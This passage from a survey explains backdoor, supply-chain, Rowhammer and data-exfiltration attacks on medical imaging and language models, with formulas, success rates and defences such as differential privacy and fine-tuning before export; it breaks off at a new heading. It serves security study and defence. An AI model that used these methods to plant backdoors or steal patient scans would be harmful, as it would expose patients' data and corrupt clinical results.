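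Some of the effect may not come from the prompt. The attacker trains the noise against an unchanged image encoder, which is also how one would make a universal perturbation. In one test, the attack success rate was 94% with the noise alone and 83% with the patch alone. The main results don't include a test of the same noise with a clean prompt, which would show whether the noise works without the backdoored prompt. If it does, replacing the prompt won't fully protect the hospital. The attacker also needs a way to edit patients' scans, because the noise has to be in the image file.

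BAPLe attacks classification, so its results don't show that a learned prompt could make a segmentation model draw a false outline. A similar route might exist for in-context segmentation models, which take a few example images with their masks and apply the same task to a new scan. Whoever supplies the examples could pair marked images with empty masks. But the model would have to link the mark to empty masks from only a handful of examples, and it might instead produce worse masks for every scan.

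### Small edits to stored weights

*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) describes an attacker who trains a backdoor into a public model while keeping every weight close to its original value. If $\theta_i$ is an original weight and $\tilde{\theta}_i$ the altered one, the rule is

$$|\tilde{\theta}_i - \theta_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

After each training step, the attacker brings any weight that has gone past this limit back within it. The loss trains the altered model to match the original's output on clean images, including its mistakes, which makes the two hard to tell apart by testing. The attacker then posts the altered model on a fake website or breaks into the site that hosts the original.

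This method still needs training and some images. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) proposes to avoid both by model editing, or changing a model's stored contents directly instead of training it on examples. That would help an attacker who has no suitable medical images. It would save little time for an attacker who has them, since BadVSFM needed less than three hours of training to plant a backdoor in SAM 2. With either method, the attacker has to persuade a hospital or its supplier to use the altered copy.

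### Backdoors in the architecture

Many model files contain a graph as well as weights. The graph lists in order the operations that the computer applies to the image. An architectural backdoor adds operations that check for a trigger and change the result if they find it. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the graph, so the added operations would remain. But they might stop detecting the trigger if they rely on features that fine-tuning has changed.

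According to *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first architectural backdoor in 2023. It worked on small vision networks, responded only to checkerboard patterns and was fairly weak. Langford and colleagues later published a more flexible design.

Küchler and colleagues use the architecture to attack other people's requests. Servers often process requests from several users together, as a batch, because this uses the hardware more efficiently. Each user's result should depend only on that user's input. The backdoor breaks this separation when the attacker sends a request that contains the trigger. There are three versions:

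- A "get" attack gives the attacker a copy of the victim's output.
- A "set" attack replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
- A "steer" attack shifts the internal features for the victim's request, so that the model behaves in a way the attacker chose.

Get and set attacks copy data from one place in the batch to another, so they always work once the trigger activates them. Küchler and colleagues did not test these attacks separately, but they did test steering on three language models. With the best choice of layer, steering made the models repeat the user's question in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. Steering at a poorly chosen layer had no effect on one model. This is only a small obstacle, because an attacker can try every layer beforehand.

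Küchler and colleagues state that the attacks also apply to vision models, but didn't test any. If an imaging company segmented scans from several hospitals in one batch, a get attack would give the attacker another patient's mask, and a set attack would give a clinician a mask from a different scan. Added operations could probably copy the scan itself too, since it passes through the same graph.

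The attacker would have to alter the model and have user access to the service, and couldn't choose which patients' scans shared the batch. A hospital that runs its own copy of the model is much less exposed, because outsiders can't send scans to it. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to another format or host fine-tuned versions.

They also built a tool that can prove that a graph keeps users' data separate. It gives each user's data a number and tracks these numbers through every operation. For each value, it stores only the smallest and largest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. If these are 2 and 5, at least two users' data have mixed. If both are 2, the value depends on user 2 alone.

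Küchler and colleagues ran the tool on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, though only for the input sizes they tested, and found leaks in 269. It did neither for the remaining 1,050. The tool needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, so it can't analyse every model.

The 269 leaks were unintentional. They came from an operation that compresses numbers to 8 bits and sets the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One user's extreme value therefore changes how the model rounds everyone else's numbers. This would be hard to exploit, but a patient's result can depend slightly on who else is in the batch.

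### Flaws in MONAI's file loading

Opening a model file can be dangerous even if the model inside is harmless. Python programs often store data in a format called pickle, which can include instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. MONAI, a widely used open-source toolkit for medical imaging, loaded some files in this format without adequate checks.

OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists two such flaws from September 2025. Both affect MONAI versions up to and including 1.5.0 and have a severity of 8.8 out of 10. *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) concerns checkpoints, the files that hold a model's weights, and notes that users commonly download these from other platforms to save training time. *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) concerns a function that handles data.

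In both cases, a malicious file could run code on the computer that loads it, typically with the same permissions as the person or program that opened the file. The code could replace a sound model with a backdoored one, alter masks after the model produces them, or read patient images. It can therefore do more than a backdoor in the weights, and it needs no trigger.

Both OSV entries state that no fixed version was known when they were published, but this is out of date. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists security fixes for the two underlying advisories, and the release files are from 22 September 2025, two weeks after OSV published the entries.

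A later advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (April 2026), describes a similar flaw, unsafe pickle loading in Auto3DSeg, MONAI's tool for automated 3D segmentation. It refers readers to version 1.5.2. In *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)*, the security firm SecureLayer7 disputes that this version solved the problem. MONAI's release notes, *What’s new in 1.5.2*, give the firm some support because they mention only one security fix, under a different advisory number.

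According to MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0*, Auto3DSeg now saves its settings as JSON, a plain data format that can't run code, and another file reader no longer accepts pickle by default. Users can switch pickle back on for Auto3DSeg. A hospital with version 1.5.1 has the fixes for the two 2025 flaws but not these later changes.

None of these updates can detect a backdoor in the weights, so a checkpoint that loads safely may still contain a tampered model.

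### Flipping bits in memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. When a program accesses certain rows of a chip very often, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and turn a 1 into a 0, or a 0 into a 1. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let one program change another's data without permission to write to it.

A single bit can matter a great deal. Many deployed networks store each weight as eight bits, $b_0$ to $b_7$, and a step size $\Delta$:

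$$w = \Delta\Big(-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\Big)$$

If the bits encode the number 5, flipping $b_7$ turns it into −123. A small positive weight becomes a large negative one.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, designed a backdoor that can be added to a network already in use by changing some of its bits. They found the features in the last layer that most influence the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants, and made a trigger that activates them. They then calculated which bits to change so that these features would push the network towards that class. In a classifier of small everyday photographs, changing 84 of 88 million bits made the network assign 92% of test images with the trigger to the target class.

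Roy and colleagues point out that Rakin and colleagues' method assumes an attacker can flip any bit, whereas only about 0.05% of cells in real memory are vulnerable. The vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip, even among chips of the same model, and an attack usually flips other bits by accident. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports the first complete attack of this kind on actual hardware, which flipped 10 bits out of 2.2 million.

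Roy and colleagues instead start from the flips that a particular chip can produce, including accidental ones, and build the backdoor from them. On three memory chips and two small image classifiers, their attack success rate (ASR) was close to 90%, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%. This suggests that differences between chips make the attack more laborious but don't prevent it.

Until recently, these attacks on classifiers targeted models running on a computer's main processor. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) extended them to models running on a graphics chip built into the processor, which shares the computer's main memory. Across three classifiers in two number formats, ASR averaged 88.9% and accuracy on clean images averaged 86.3%. All the tests ran on one desktop with an older Intel processor. Hospitals are more likely to run large models on separate graphics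 cards, which keep the weights in their own memory, where this attack wouldn't reach them. However, Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have used Rowhammer on that kind of memory too.

To use Rowhammer, the attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, know the model and measure the faults in that machine's memory in advance. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can pause the program that runs the model. On an ordinary Linux system, that requires administrator rights or the user account running the program, and someone with that much access could probably tamper with the masks directly. Rowhammer makes more sense on a shared cloud server, where the attacker rents space on the machine but can't access the hospital's files. The attack doesn't change the stored model file, so comparing that file with the original wouldn't reveal it. Restarting the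 machine and reloading the model would normally remove the changes.

A backdoor added by flipping bits in a segmentation model's weights might be able to make the model produce an empty mask. The last layers of a mask decoder use the same weights for every pixel, so a few flipped bits there could affect the whole mask. Producing a precise false outline would be much harder, because the attacker would have to control the result pixel by pixel using only the bits that happen to flip on the chip.

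## Can a tampered pretrained model capture the patient images used to fine-tune it?

A tampered pretrained model can capture some of the images used to fine-tune it, at least if it is an image classifier. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of pretrained models so that fine-tuning wrote some of the training examples into them, then read those examples back out. The images were everyday photographs, and those recovered from a large model were small and grey. The method relies on a classification loss and full fine-tuning, so it doesn't carry over directly to SAM or MedSAM. A weaker attack, which only reveals whether a known record was in the training data, works under more conditions.

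### How one unit records an image

A unit in a network layer multiplies each value of its input $x$ by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $h$. When the unit is active, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = g$$

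The weight gradient is therefore a multiple of the image, and the bias gradient is the multiplier. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by minus the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient, so

$$\Delta w = -\eta g\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta g, \qquad \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta b} = x$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.7, the gradient $g$ is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The weights then change by −0.06 and −0.21, and the bias changes by −0.3. Dividing each weight change by the bias change recovers the pixel values, 0.2 and 0.7. The attacker published the original weights, so they need only the fine-tuned ones to calculate these changes.

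Units in an ordinary network respond to many images, and the changes those images make to a unit's weights blend together, so the attacker has to choose $w$ and $b$ to make the unit fire rarely. Training processes images in batches, and two images that fire the unit in the same batch would also mix. With $D$ training images and batches of $B$, the share of images that fire the unit should be more than $1/D$ but far less than $1/B$. In a test with 10,000 images and batches of 64, Feng and Tramèr set this share to 0.1%, or about ten images per unit. An attacker could estimate the right setting from a similar public dataset.

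### Why the unit must switch itself off

If ten images can fire the unit and training passes over them many times, later updates will soon mix the first image with the others. Suppose a second image, with pixel brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, fires the same unit with a gradient of 2. The total changes are then −0.24 and −0.23 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.48, 0.46), a blend that matches neither image.

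Earlier attacks avoided this problem because the attacker saw the gradients at every step. Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the finished model, so they designed a unit that works once and then stays off, which they call a data trap. If $\hat{x}$ is the captured image, the unit's response to a later image $x$, before the cut-off at zero, is

$$w' \cdot x + b' = (w \cdot x + b) - \eta g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1)$$

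Brightness values lie between 0 and 1, so the last bracket is at least 1 and, if $g$ is positive, the response to every later image falls by at least $\eta g$. In the example, the response to the second image falls by 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. A response that would have been 0.2 becomes −0.175. The unit then outputs zero and its gradients are zero, so the first image stays in the weights.

This works only if $g$ is positive and large, so the attacker connects the trap to the class scores through a very large weight. When the trap fires, it overwhelms the rest of the network, and the model predicts some arbitrary class with near certainty. If that class is wrong, training sharply lowers the trap's output and switches it off.

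With $C$ classes and a randomly initialised final layer, the prediction is wrong with probability $1 - 1/C$. This is 99% for the 101 classes in one of Feng and Tramèr's datasets, but only 50% for a yes-or-no question such as whether a scan shows a tumour. When the prediction is right, $g$ is negative and the trap opens wider, so it records a blend of many images and can ruin the model. An attacker who also supplies the final layer can largely avoid this by connecting the trap to a class that the captured images are unlikely to belong to.

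### From a small network to a vision transformer

Feng and Tramèr first put 64 traps in a small network and trained it on 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Most of the recovered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Feng and Tramèr then attacked a vision transformer, the type of network that SAM uses as its image encoder. Their model divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches and keeps 768 features for each one. A single trap would capture only one patch, and different traps would capture patches from different photographs. They therefore built families of 49 traps, one for each patch position. The traps in a family all respond to an average over the whole image, so they tend to fire on the same photograph.

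In this design, the traps take up 320 of the 768 features, which leaves room to store each patch as only 8 by 8 grey pixels. A recovered image is therefore grey and measures 56 by 56 pixels. The photographs were still recognisable. CT and MRI scans are already grey, so they would lose only detail. The outline of the body and the large organs would probably be visible at that size, but a small tumour might not be.

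Feng and Tramèr report recovering dozens of training examples across their image and text tasks. The layer that holds the traps has 3,072 units, enough to capture at most 62 whole images. An attacker who captures only one 16-by-16-pixel patch per image could recover patches from potentially thousands of images. Feng and Tramèr point out that a single patch may contain a person's face.

The attacker can also target a particular kind of image. A trap whose weights are a picture tends to capture similar pictures, so one built from a chest X-ray would probably capture other chest X-rays.

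The traps made the model noticeably less accurate. On the 101-class dataset, an ordinary transformer reached a test accuracy of 95.0%, while the tampered one reached 82.6%. A hospital that compared several pretrained models would have little reason to pick the tampered one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a larger model could recover the lost accuracy, but they didn't test this. They also report only runs in which the model kept working.

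### Weights or queries

What the attacker learns depends on their access to the fine-tuned model.

| Access | What the attacker can learn | Where Feng and Tramèr showed it |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned weights | Whole training images or sentences | Small networks and transformers |
| Answers with class scores | Whether one chosen image was in the training data | Image classifiers with mostly frozen weights |
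| Answers with class scores, for any input the attacker likes | A training image, rebuilt pixel by pixel | A small network, with fewer than 10,000 queries |

An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can rebuild an image by raising one input value until the trap switches on. That value gives the ratio between the trap's bias and one of its weights, and repeating the search for every pixel gives the whole image up to a constant factor. The search may need input values that no real image contains. A clinical product that accepts only normal image files and returns only a mask would probably block this search.

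The weights are the greater risk. A hospital that shares its fine-tuned model openly gives the original publisher everything the attack needs.

### Would a data trap work in a segmentation model?

The shut-off argument depends on the network predicting one wrong class. A segmentation model instead makes a separate decision for every pixel. With cross-entropy averaged over $N$ pixels, the gradient that reaches the trap is

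$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (q_j - y_j)\, a_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the predicted probability that pixel $j$ belongs to the object, $y_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not, and $a_j$ is the effect of the trap on that pixel's score. Pixels inside and outside the object contribute with opposite signs, and $a_j$ depends on the mask decoder and the user's prompt. The sum is therefore not guaranteed to be positive, whereas the $1 - 1/C$ argument nearly guarantees this for a classifier with many classes. A Dice loss adds another difficulty because its gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is very certain, and the trap makes the model very certain. An attacker might find a way around these problems, but Feng and Tramèr tested only classification.

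Another obstacle is that SAM divides each image into 4,096 patches instead of 49, so a family with one trap per patch would need more than the 3,072 units in the layer that Feng and Tramèr used.

The choice of optimiser matters too. Feng and Tramèr assume plain SGD, not a rescaling optimiser such as AdamW. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, point out that the first step of a rescaling optimiser depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient rather than its size. In the two-pixel example, both weights and the bias would each change by about −0.1. The ratio would be (1, 1), as it would for any other image without black pixels, so the simple trap would record almost nothing about the picture.

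### Later attacks on LoRA and adapters

Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. LoRA defeats their trap as designed because it freezes the pretrained weights, so a trap placed there can't record anything. Any captured image would have to be stored in the small matrices that LoRA adds.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows how to capture fine-tuning images in federated learning, which hospitals use to train a shared model without exchanging images. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a central server. In MineGrad, the server is the attacker. It supplies a tampered model and tampered LoRA matrices, designed so that the gradient for each column of one matrix is dominated by a single image patch. A rank-4 matrix can reveal four patches, and the attack uses several layers to recover more.

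Sami and colleagues recovered small everyday photographs from a vision transformer. The average difference from the originals was about 0.2 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. In their attack, however, the server receives the gradients from a single round of training, which someone who only publishes a model does not. The attack also does not try to keep the model accurate, though Sami and colleagues argue that the images may be stolen before anyone notices.

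Shi and colleagues also assume a malicious server, but their attack keeps the model useful and works with Adam and AdamW. They tamper with an adapter so that each training example has its own unit, which training updates at most once. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the examples used to fine-tune four language models. Text is easier to recover than images in one respect, because the attacker can match an imprecise result to the nearest word in a vocabulary, and there is no such vocabulary for pixels.

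High resolution may give scans some protection. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) tested gradient attacks on LoRA-adapted vision transformers and found that they exposed low-resolution images but failed on high-resolution ones. Tampering may also reveal the attacker, since *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes MineGrad and a related attack on adapters as easier to detect than attacks that don't change the model's weights.

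An attacker can also tamper with the code that comes with a model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the code that defines a language model. During fine-tuning, the hidden code finds strings such as passwords and trains the model to memorise them, without adding anything to the loss that the user sees. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the attacker could later recover over 98% of the planted secrets exactly, using only queries. The result doesn't transfer directly to scans, because the code searches for patterns in text. But adding a second task to training did make a brain MRI segmentation model memorise images in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024; see the next section).

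### Was this patient in the training data?

A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a record the attacker already has. Models usually have a lower loss on their training examples than on others, but the difference is often too small to be useful. In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) widened this difference by tampering with the pretrained model.

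For an image model, the attacker first trains the model to do badly on the target records while keeping its performance on other data. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the balance between the two aims, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{other data}} \mathcal{L} \;-\; (1-\alpha) \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{targets}} \mathcal{L}$$

If the user then fine-tunes on a target, the model's loss on it drops sharply; otherwise the loss stays high. For language models, Wen and colleagues took the opposite approach by making the model memorise the targets, so that it would gradually forget those missing from the fine-tuning data.

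The table shows how many targets in the training data the attack identified when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of the targets outside the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean pretrained model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, hospital notes with invented patient records added | 2.4% | 93.3% |

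The tampering was hard to notice. After fine-tuning, the tampered model reached 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the clean model. On the hospital notes, it had a lower loss than the clean model, so it would have looked like the better choice.

The hospital test used made-up sentences that linked a fake name to a rare disease. These sentences resemble one another and stand out from ordinary notes, which probably makes them easier to detect than real records. The attacker also had the exact sentences in advance. In another test, with invented personal details, the attack also worked on records it hadn't targeted (66%, compared with 87% for targets and 5% without tampering).

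Unlike the data trap, this attack has worked with several fine-tuning methods. When the user trained only the final layer of an image model, the tampering raised the detection rate from 2.4% to 32.4%. With LoRA on a language model, the rate rose from 2.0% to 32.6%.

How much an attacker learns about a patient by confirming that their scan was in the training data depends on the dataset. If a hospital fine-tuned the model only on people with liver cancer, the attacker learns the diagnosis. If the data came from everyone who had a CT scan there, the attacker learns little more than that the person was a patient. The attacker must already have the scan, which may well show the disease anyway. The attack would reveal more if the scan were older and unremarkable, or if the attacker couldn't interpret it.

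A low error rate can also mislead when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has scans of 1,000 people, ten of whom were in that data. At the ImageNet rates, the attack would correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag about ten.

Wen and colleagues didn't test segmentation models. To measure the loss on a scan, an attacker would normally need the correct mask and the model's probability for each pixel, but many clinical tools return only the final mask.

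### Does differential privacy protect against these attacks?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let $M$ be the training method, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. For every set $S$ of possible models, the method must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If we ignore it, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that including a patient's image can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the limit is about 3,000 times.

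The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise to every weight. This should make an image in a data trap unrecognisable. If the maximum length is 1, a gradient spread evenly over a trap's 3,072 pixel weights contributes at most about 0.018 to each weight. In Feng and Tramèr's experiments, the noise added to each weight at every step had a standard deviation of 1.

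It is harder to hide whether an image was used for fine-tuning than to hide its contents, because the attacker needs only a yes or no. Feng and Tramèr designed a backdoor that concentrates the target image's whole gradient on a few weights that no other image affects. The resulting leakage comes close to the maximum that the differential privacy guarantee allows. Many practitioners had accepted an $\varepsilon$ of 8 or more because they assumed that real leakage was far below that limit.

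With the backdoor, the leakage was 64% to 73% of the guaranteed limit on $\varepsilon$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, that much leakage still allows an outcome to be about 300 times as likely with the patient's image as without it. Feng and Tramèr calculated these figures from the backdoor's design instead of measuring them in repeated attacks, and assumed that the gradient concentrated perfectly. They estimate the true concentration at 97% or more, which would lower the figures slightly. The experiments used small image classifiers with most of the weights frozen.

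Differential privacy still holds under this attack, because its guarantee applies even if the pretrained weights are malicious. But a hospital using a model from an untrusted source should assume that the leak could be as large as the stated $\varepsilon$ allows, and choose a small $\varepsilon$. That may reduce accuracy. On a ten-class task with only the final layer trained, Feng and Tramèr's classifier was right 36% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 42% at an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

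Hospitals also need to check whether the privacy guarantee covers each image or each patient. DP-SGD normally protects single images, but one patient's CT scan can supply hundreds of slices. If the training data includes 100 slices from one patient, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ for that patient can be up to 100 times the stated one, unless the hospital limits the influence of each patient instead of each image.

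## Can a trained model carry patient images out of a hospital?

A trained model can carry patient images out of a hospital if the attacker controls how the hospital trains it. Researchers have hidden dozens of whole CT and MRI volumes in segmentation models that still worked, and have trained another model to return its training images on request. Fine-tuning a model before it leaves the hospital defeats the older hiding methods. An attack from September 2026 survives fine-tuning, though the recovered images get worse. None of these experiments used SAM or MedSAM.

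The attacker here is involved in the hospital's training, unlike a publisher who sets data traps in a pretrained model. This could be an employee, an outside researcher with remote access or a supplier of training code. The attacker can't copy the images out but will later receive the finished model or be able to query it. If the attacker can only query the model, a memory backdoor can make it output a stored image when it receives a particular trigger. An attacker who receives the model file can instead write the image data into the weights during training and read it back from the file later, without using a trigger or running the model.

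### Pixel Pirate: a trigger for every stored image

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, first released in November 2024, describes a memory backdoor for vision models called Pixel Pirate. Tampered training code teaches the network two tasks at once. Let $t_i$ be the trigger with index $i$, and $p_i$ the piece of a training image stored under that index. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}(f(t_i), p_i)$$

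The first term trains the network on its normal task. The second measures, pixel by pixel, how far the network's output for the trigger is from the stored piece. This backdoor needs a different trigger for every piece, whereas an ordinary one needs only one or a few.

A classifier's output is much smaller than an image. A classifier with 100 classes produces 100 scores, enough for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in one colour. Pixel Pirate therefore cuts each image into patches and retrieves them separately, which takes 27 queries for a small colour photograph. A segmentation model produces a value for every pixel, so its output can hold a complete slice of a scan.

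The most reliable trigger is a mostly black picture. Small squares encode the image's class and number, a white area marks the patch, and the brightness of the bottom row gives the colour channel. The attacker can draw the triggers from the numbering scheme alone, without smuggling out a list of them. An index beyond the last stored image returns noise, which shows the attacker where the collection ends and gives some assurance that the other images returned are real.

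### The brain MRI test

The researchers tested Pixel Pirate on about 3,000 annotated brain MRI images of 128 by 128 pixels. The model was a vision transformer with 21.7 million weights, adapted for segmentation. Without the backdoor, its Dice score was 0.877. When it memorised the entire dataset, segmentation performance fell by 4.2%, which puts Dice at about 0.84. Without a cleanly trained model for comparison, that score would raise little suspicion.

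The researchers show the quality of the recovered scans in pictures and a graph but give no score in the text. Quality fell as they stored more images, so it was lowest for the full set of 3,000. They give scores for photographs using SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas and is 1 for identical images. A transformer classifier of similar size reproduced 2,000 small photographs with an SSIM of 0.977 and 5,000 with 0.915. Its accuracy fell from 71% to about 62%, a much larger drop than the MRI model's. The researchers suggest that segmentation models are especially vulnerable because they already turn one image into another.

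The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* reports a 3% loss for a medical segmentation dataset and claims exact recovery. That claim is too strong for at least the photographs, because an SSIM of 0.915 means visible differences.

Pixel Pirate also needs a numerical score for each output. A clinical product that returns only a finished mask would reduce each stored scan to black and white. An attacker might get around this by spreading the grey levels over several triggers, but the researchers didn't test that.

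### Can a hospital spot the queries?

The researchers propose checking the entropy of each input, a measure of how varied its pixels are. If $r_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v r_v \log_2 r_v$$

A picture that is 95% black and 5% white has an entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with 8 bits for one that uses 256 brightness levels equally. The black trigger pictures therefore have unusually low entropy, and an entropy check separated them perfectly from normal inputs on three classifiers of small photographs.

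A second type of trigger hides the index in the top row of an ordinary photograph. Measuring the input's entropy barely detects it, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.59. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random trigger above a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing. Checking the classifier's output raised the AUC to at least 0.97, because the trigger makes the classifier output a patch of an image, which looks nothing like a set of class scores.

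Nobody tested the check on the MRI model. Many scans have large black borders, which lower their entropy, so the threshold would have to be set carefully. But the hidden trigger failed completely on that model, so the attacker would have to use the conspicuous one. The larger problem is that the check works only where the hospital sees the queries, and someone with a copy of the model can query it on their own computer.

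### Hiding compressed scans in the exported file

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) describes an attack by a researcher with remote access to a data lake, a secure store where outsiders can train models but can't take images away. The researcher trains a network to compress scans. Its encoder turns each slice into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The encoder also serves as the first half of a segmentation model, which gives the researcher a plausible reason to export everything. The researcher exports the codes as extra entries in the model's weights file.

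With every slice reduced to half its width and height, the file for 100 abdominal CT volumes was 828 MB, including 598 MB for the decoder. At full resolution, the file was 2.8 GB, compared with 13.5 GB using ordinary ZIP compression. For 100 brain MRI volumes, ZIP produced a smaller file than the learned compression (260 MB against 692 MB) because much of each image is plain background.

Li and colleagues measured image quality with PSNR, which depends on the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) relative to the range of brightness:

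$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{range}}{\text{typical error}}$$

The stolen CT scans had a PSNR of 38 at half resolution and 40 at full resolution. A PSNR of 40 means a typical error of 1% of the brightness range, or about 41 levels on a CT scan with 4,096. That can be as large as the difference between a tumour and the liver around it. Large structures were well preserved, however. A network trained on the stolen scans outlined livers with a Dice score of 0.926, compared with 0.928 for one trained on the originals.

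The attack's weak point was the exported segmentation model, which scored only 0.866. A data owner might also ask why it was so large.

The same team fixed both problems in a newer attack, described in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025). They removed nine repeated blocks from the decoder, which cut its size from 627 MB to 29 MB and, to their surprise, improved the images. A file with 100 CT volumes was under 500 MB, with a PSNR of about 40, and one with 100 MRI volumes was under 140 MB, with a PSNR of about 38.

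The attack is simpler if the attacker can bring a ready-made encoder into the data lake, for instance by passing it off as a foundation model. The attacker then keeps the decoder outside, and the exported segmentation network can be ordinary.

An attacker can also hide the codes without making the file larger. A weight usually takes up 32 bits, and changing the last 16 alters its value by less than 0.8%. The attacker overwrites those bits with image codes, and the network works almost exactly as before.

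### Adding noise to the weights

When Li and colleagues added a little random noise to every weight, they could no longer reconstruct any image, because decompression fails unless these codes are exact.

An attacker who expects noise can instead store a later, uncompressed stage of the code. This version tolerates small errors but needs about 40 times as much space for CT and 30 times as much for MRI, so a model of about 626 MB has room for only 4 CT or 42 MRI volumes. Destroying these codes took more noise than the segmentation model could withstand, so a data owner who protected patients this way would also ruin the model.

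Li and colleagues call this noise differential privacy, but it doesn't give the guarantee that DP-SGD does. Nothing limits how much one patient's scan can change the weights before the owner adds the noise, so the noise doesn't guarantee any value of $\varepsilon$.

### Fine-tuning before export

They also propose that the data owner take over the last stage of training. The owner would read the code for the loss, fine-tune the model on the original task, and export it only if every weight has changed.

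Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, developed a more aggressive version. It changes the early layers a lot and the late layers little. If the model has $L$ layers, the learning rate for layer $\ell$ is

$$\eta_\ell = \eta_{\text{high}} \left(\frac{\eta_{\text{low}}}{\eta_{\text{high}}}\right)^{\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}}$$

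They set $\eta_{\text{high}}$ to 0.01 and $\eta_{\text{low}}$ to 0.0001. In a five-layer network, the rates would be 0.01, 0.0032, 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001.

Damaging a model's early layers is a suitable defence against the Transpose attack, which Amit, Levy and Mirsky designed. They train a classifier to produce stored images when it is run backwards. In that direction, the early layers come last and produce the finished images, so damaging them ruins the output. The late layers keep most of what the classifier needs for its normal task.

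The table gives results against that attack on skin photographs (DermaMNIST) and two sets of chest X-rays. AUC here measures how well the model does its normal task.

| Dataset | SSIM, no defence | SSIM, ordinary fine-tuning | SSIM, layer-wise fine-tuning | AUC, no defence | AUC, layer-wise fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.956 | 0.732 | 0.115 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
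| ChestMNIST, 224 × 224 | 0.854 | 0.611 | 0.207 | 0.679 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 512 × 512 | 0.712 | 0.542 | 0.133 | 0.497 | 0.662 |

The defence clearly works here, but the attack was weak on the larger images. On MIMIC-CXR the attacker's model performed no better than chance, so no data owner would have approved it for export. The varying learning rate also explains only part of the improvement. A uniformly high rate lowered SSIM nearly as far on DermaMNIST (to 0.136) and ChestMNIST (to 0.230). The difference was larger on MIMIC-CXR, where the uniform rate left SSIM at 0.305 and the model still performed no better than chance.

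Every kind of fine-tuning worked against image codes hidden in the last bits of the weights. This is unsurprising, since changing a weight of 0.05 by only 0.0001 scrambles nearly all of its last 16 bits. But the test was easy, because Thellier and colleagues used their own version of the attack, whose encoding lost information even without a defence. With the layer-wise method, the model in this test never recovered its performance on MIMIC-CXR. Thellier and colleagues attribute this to the densely connected network they used for that dataset, and advise data owners to monitor performance during fine-tuning.

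They also warned that an attacker could adapt by placing image codes in the weights before training starts, and they then built such an attack.

### Weight replacement

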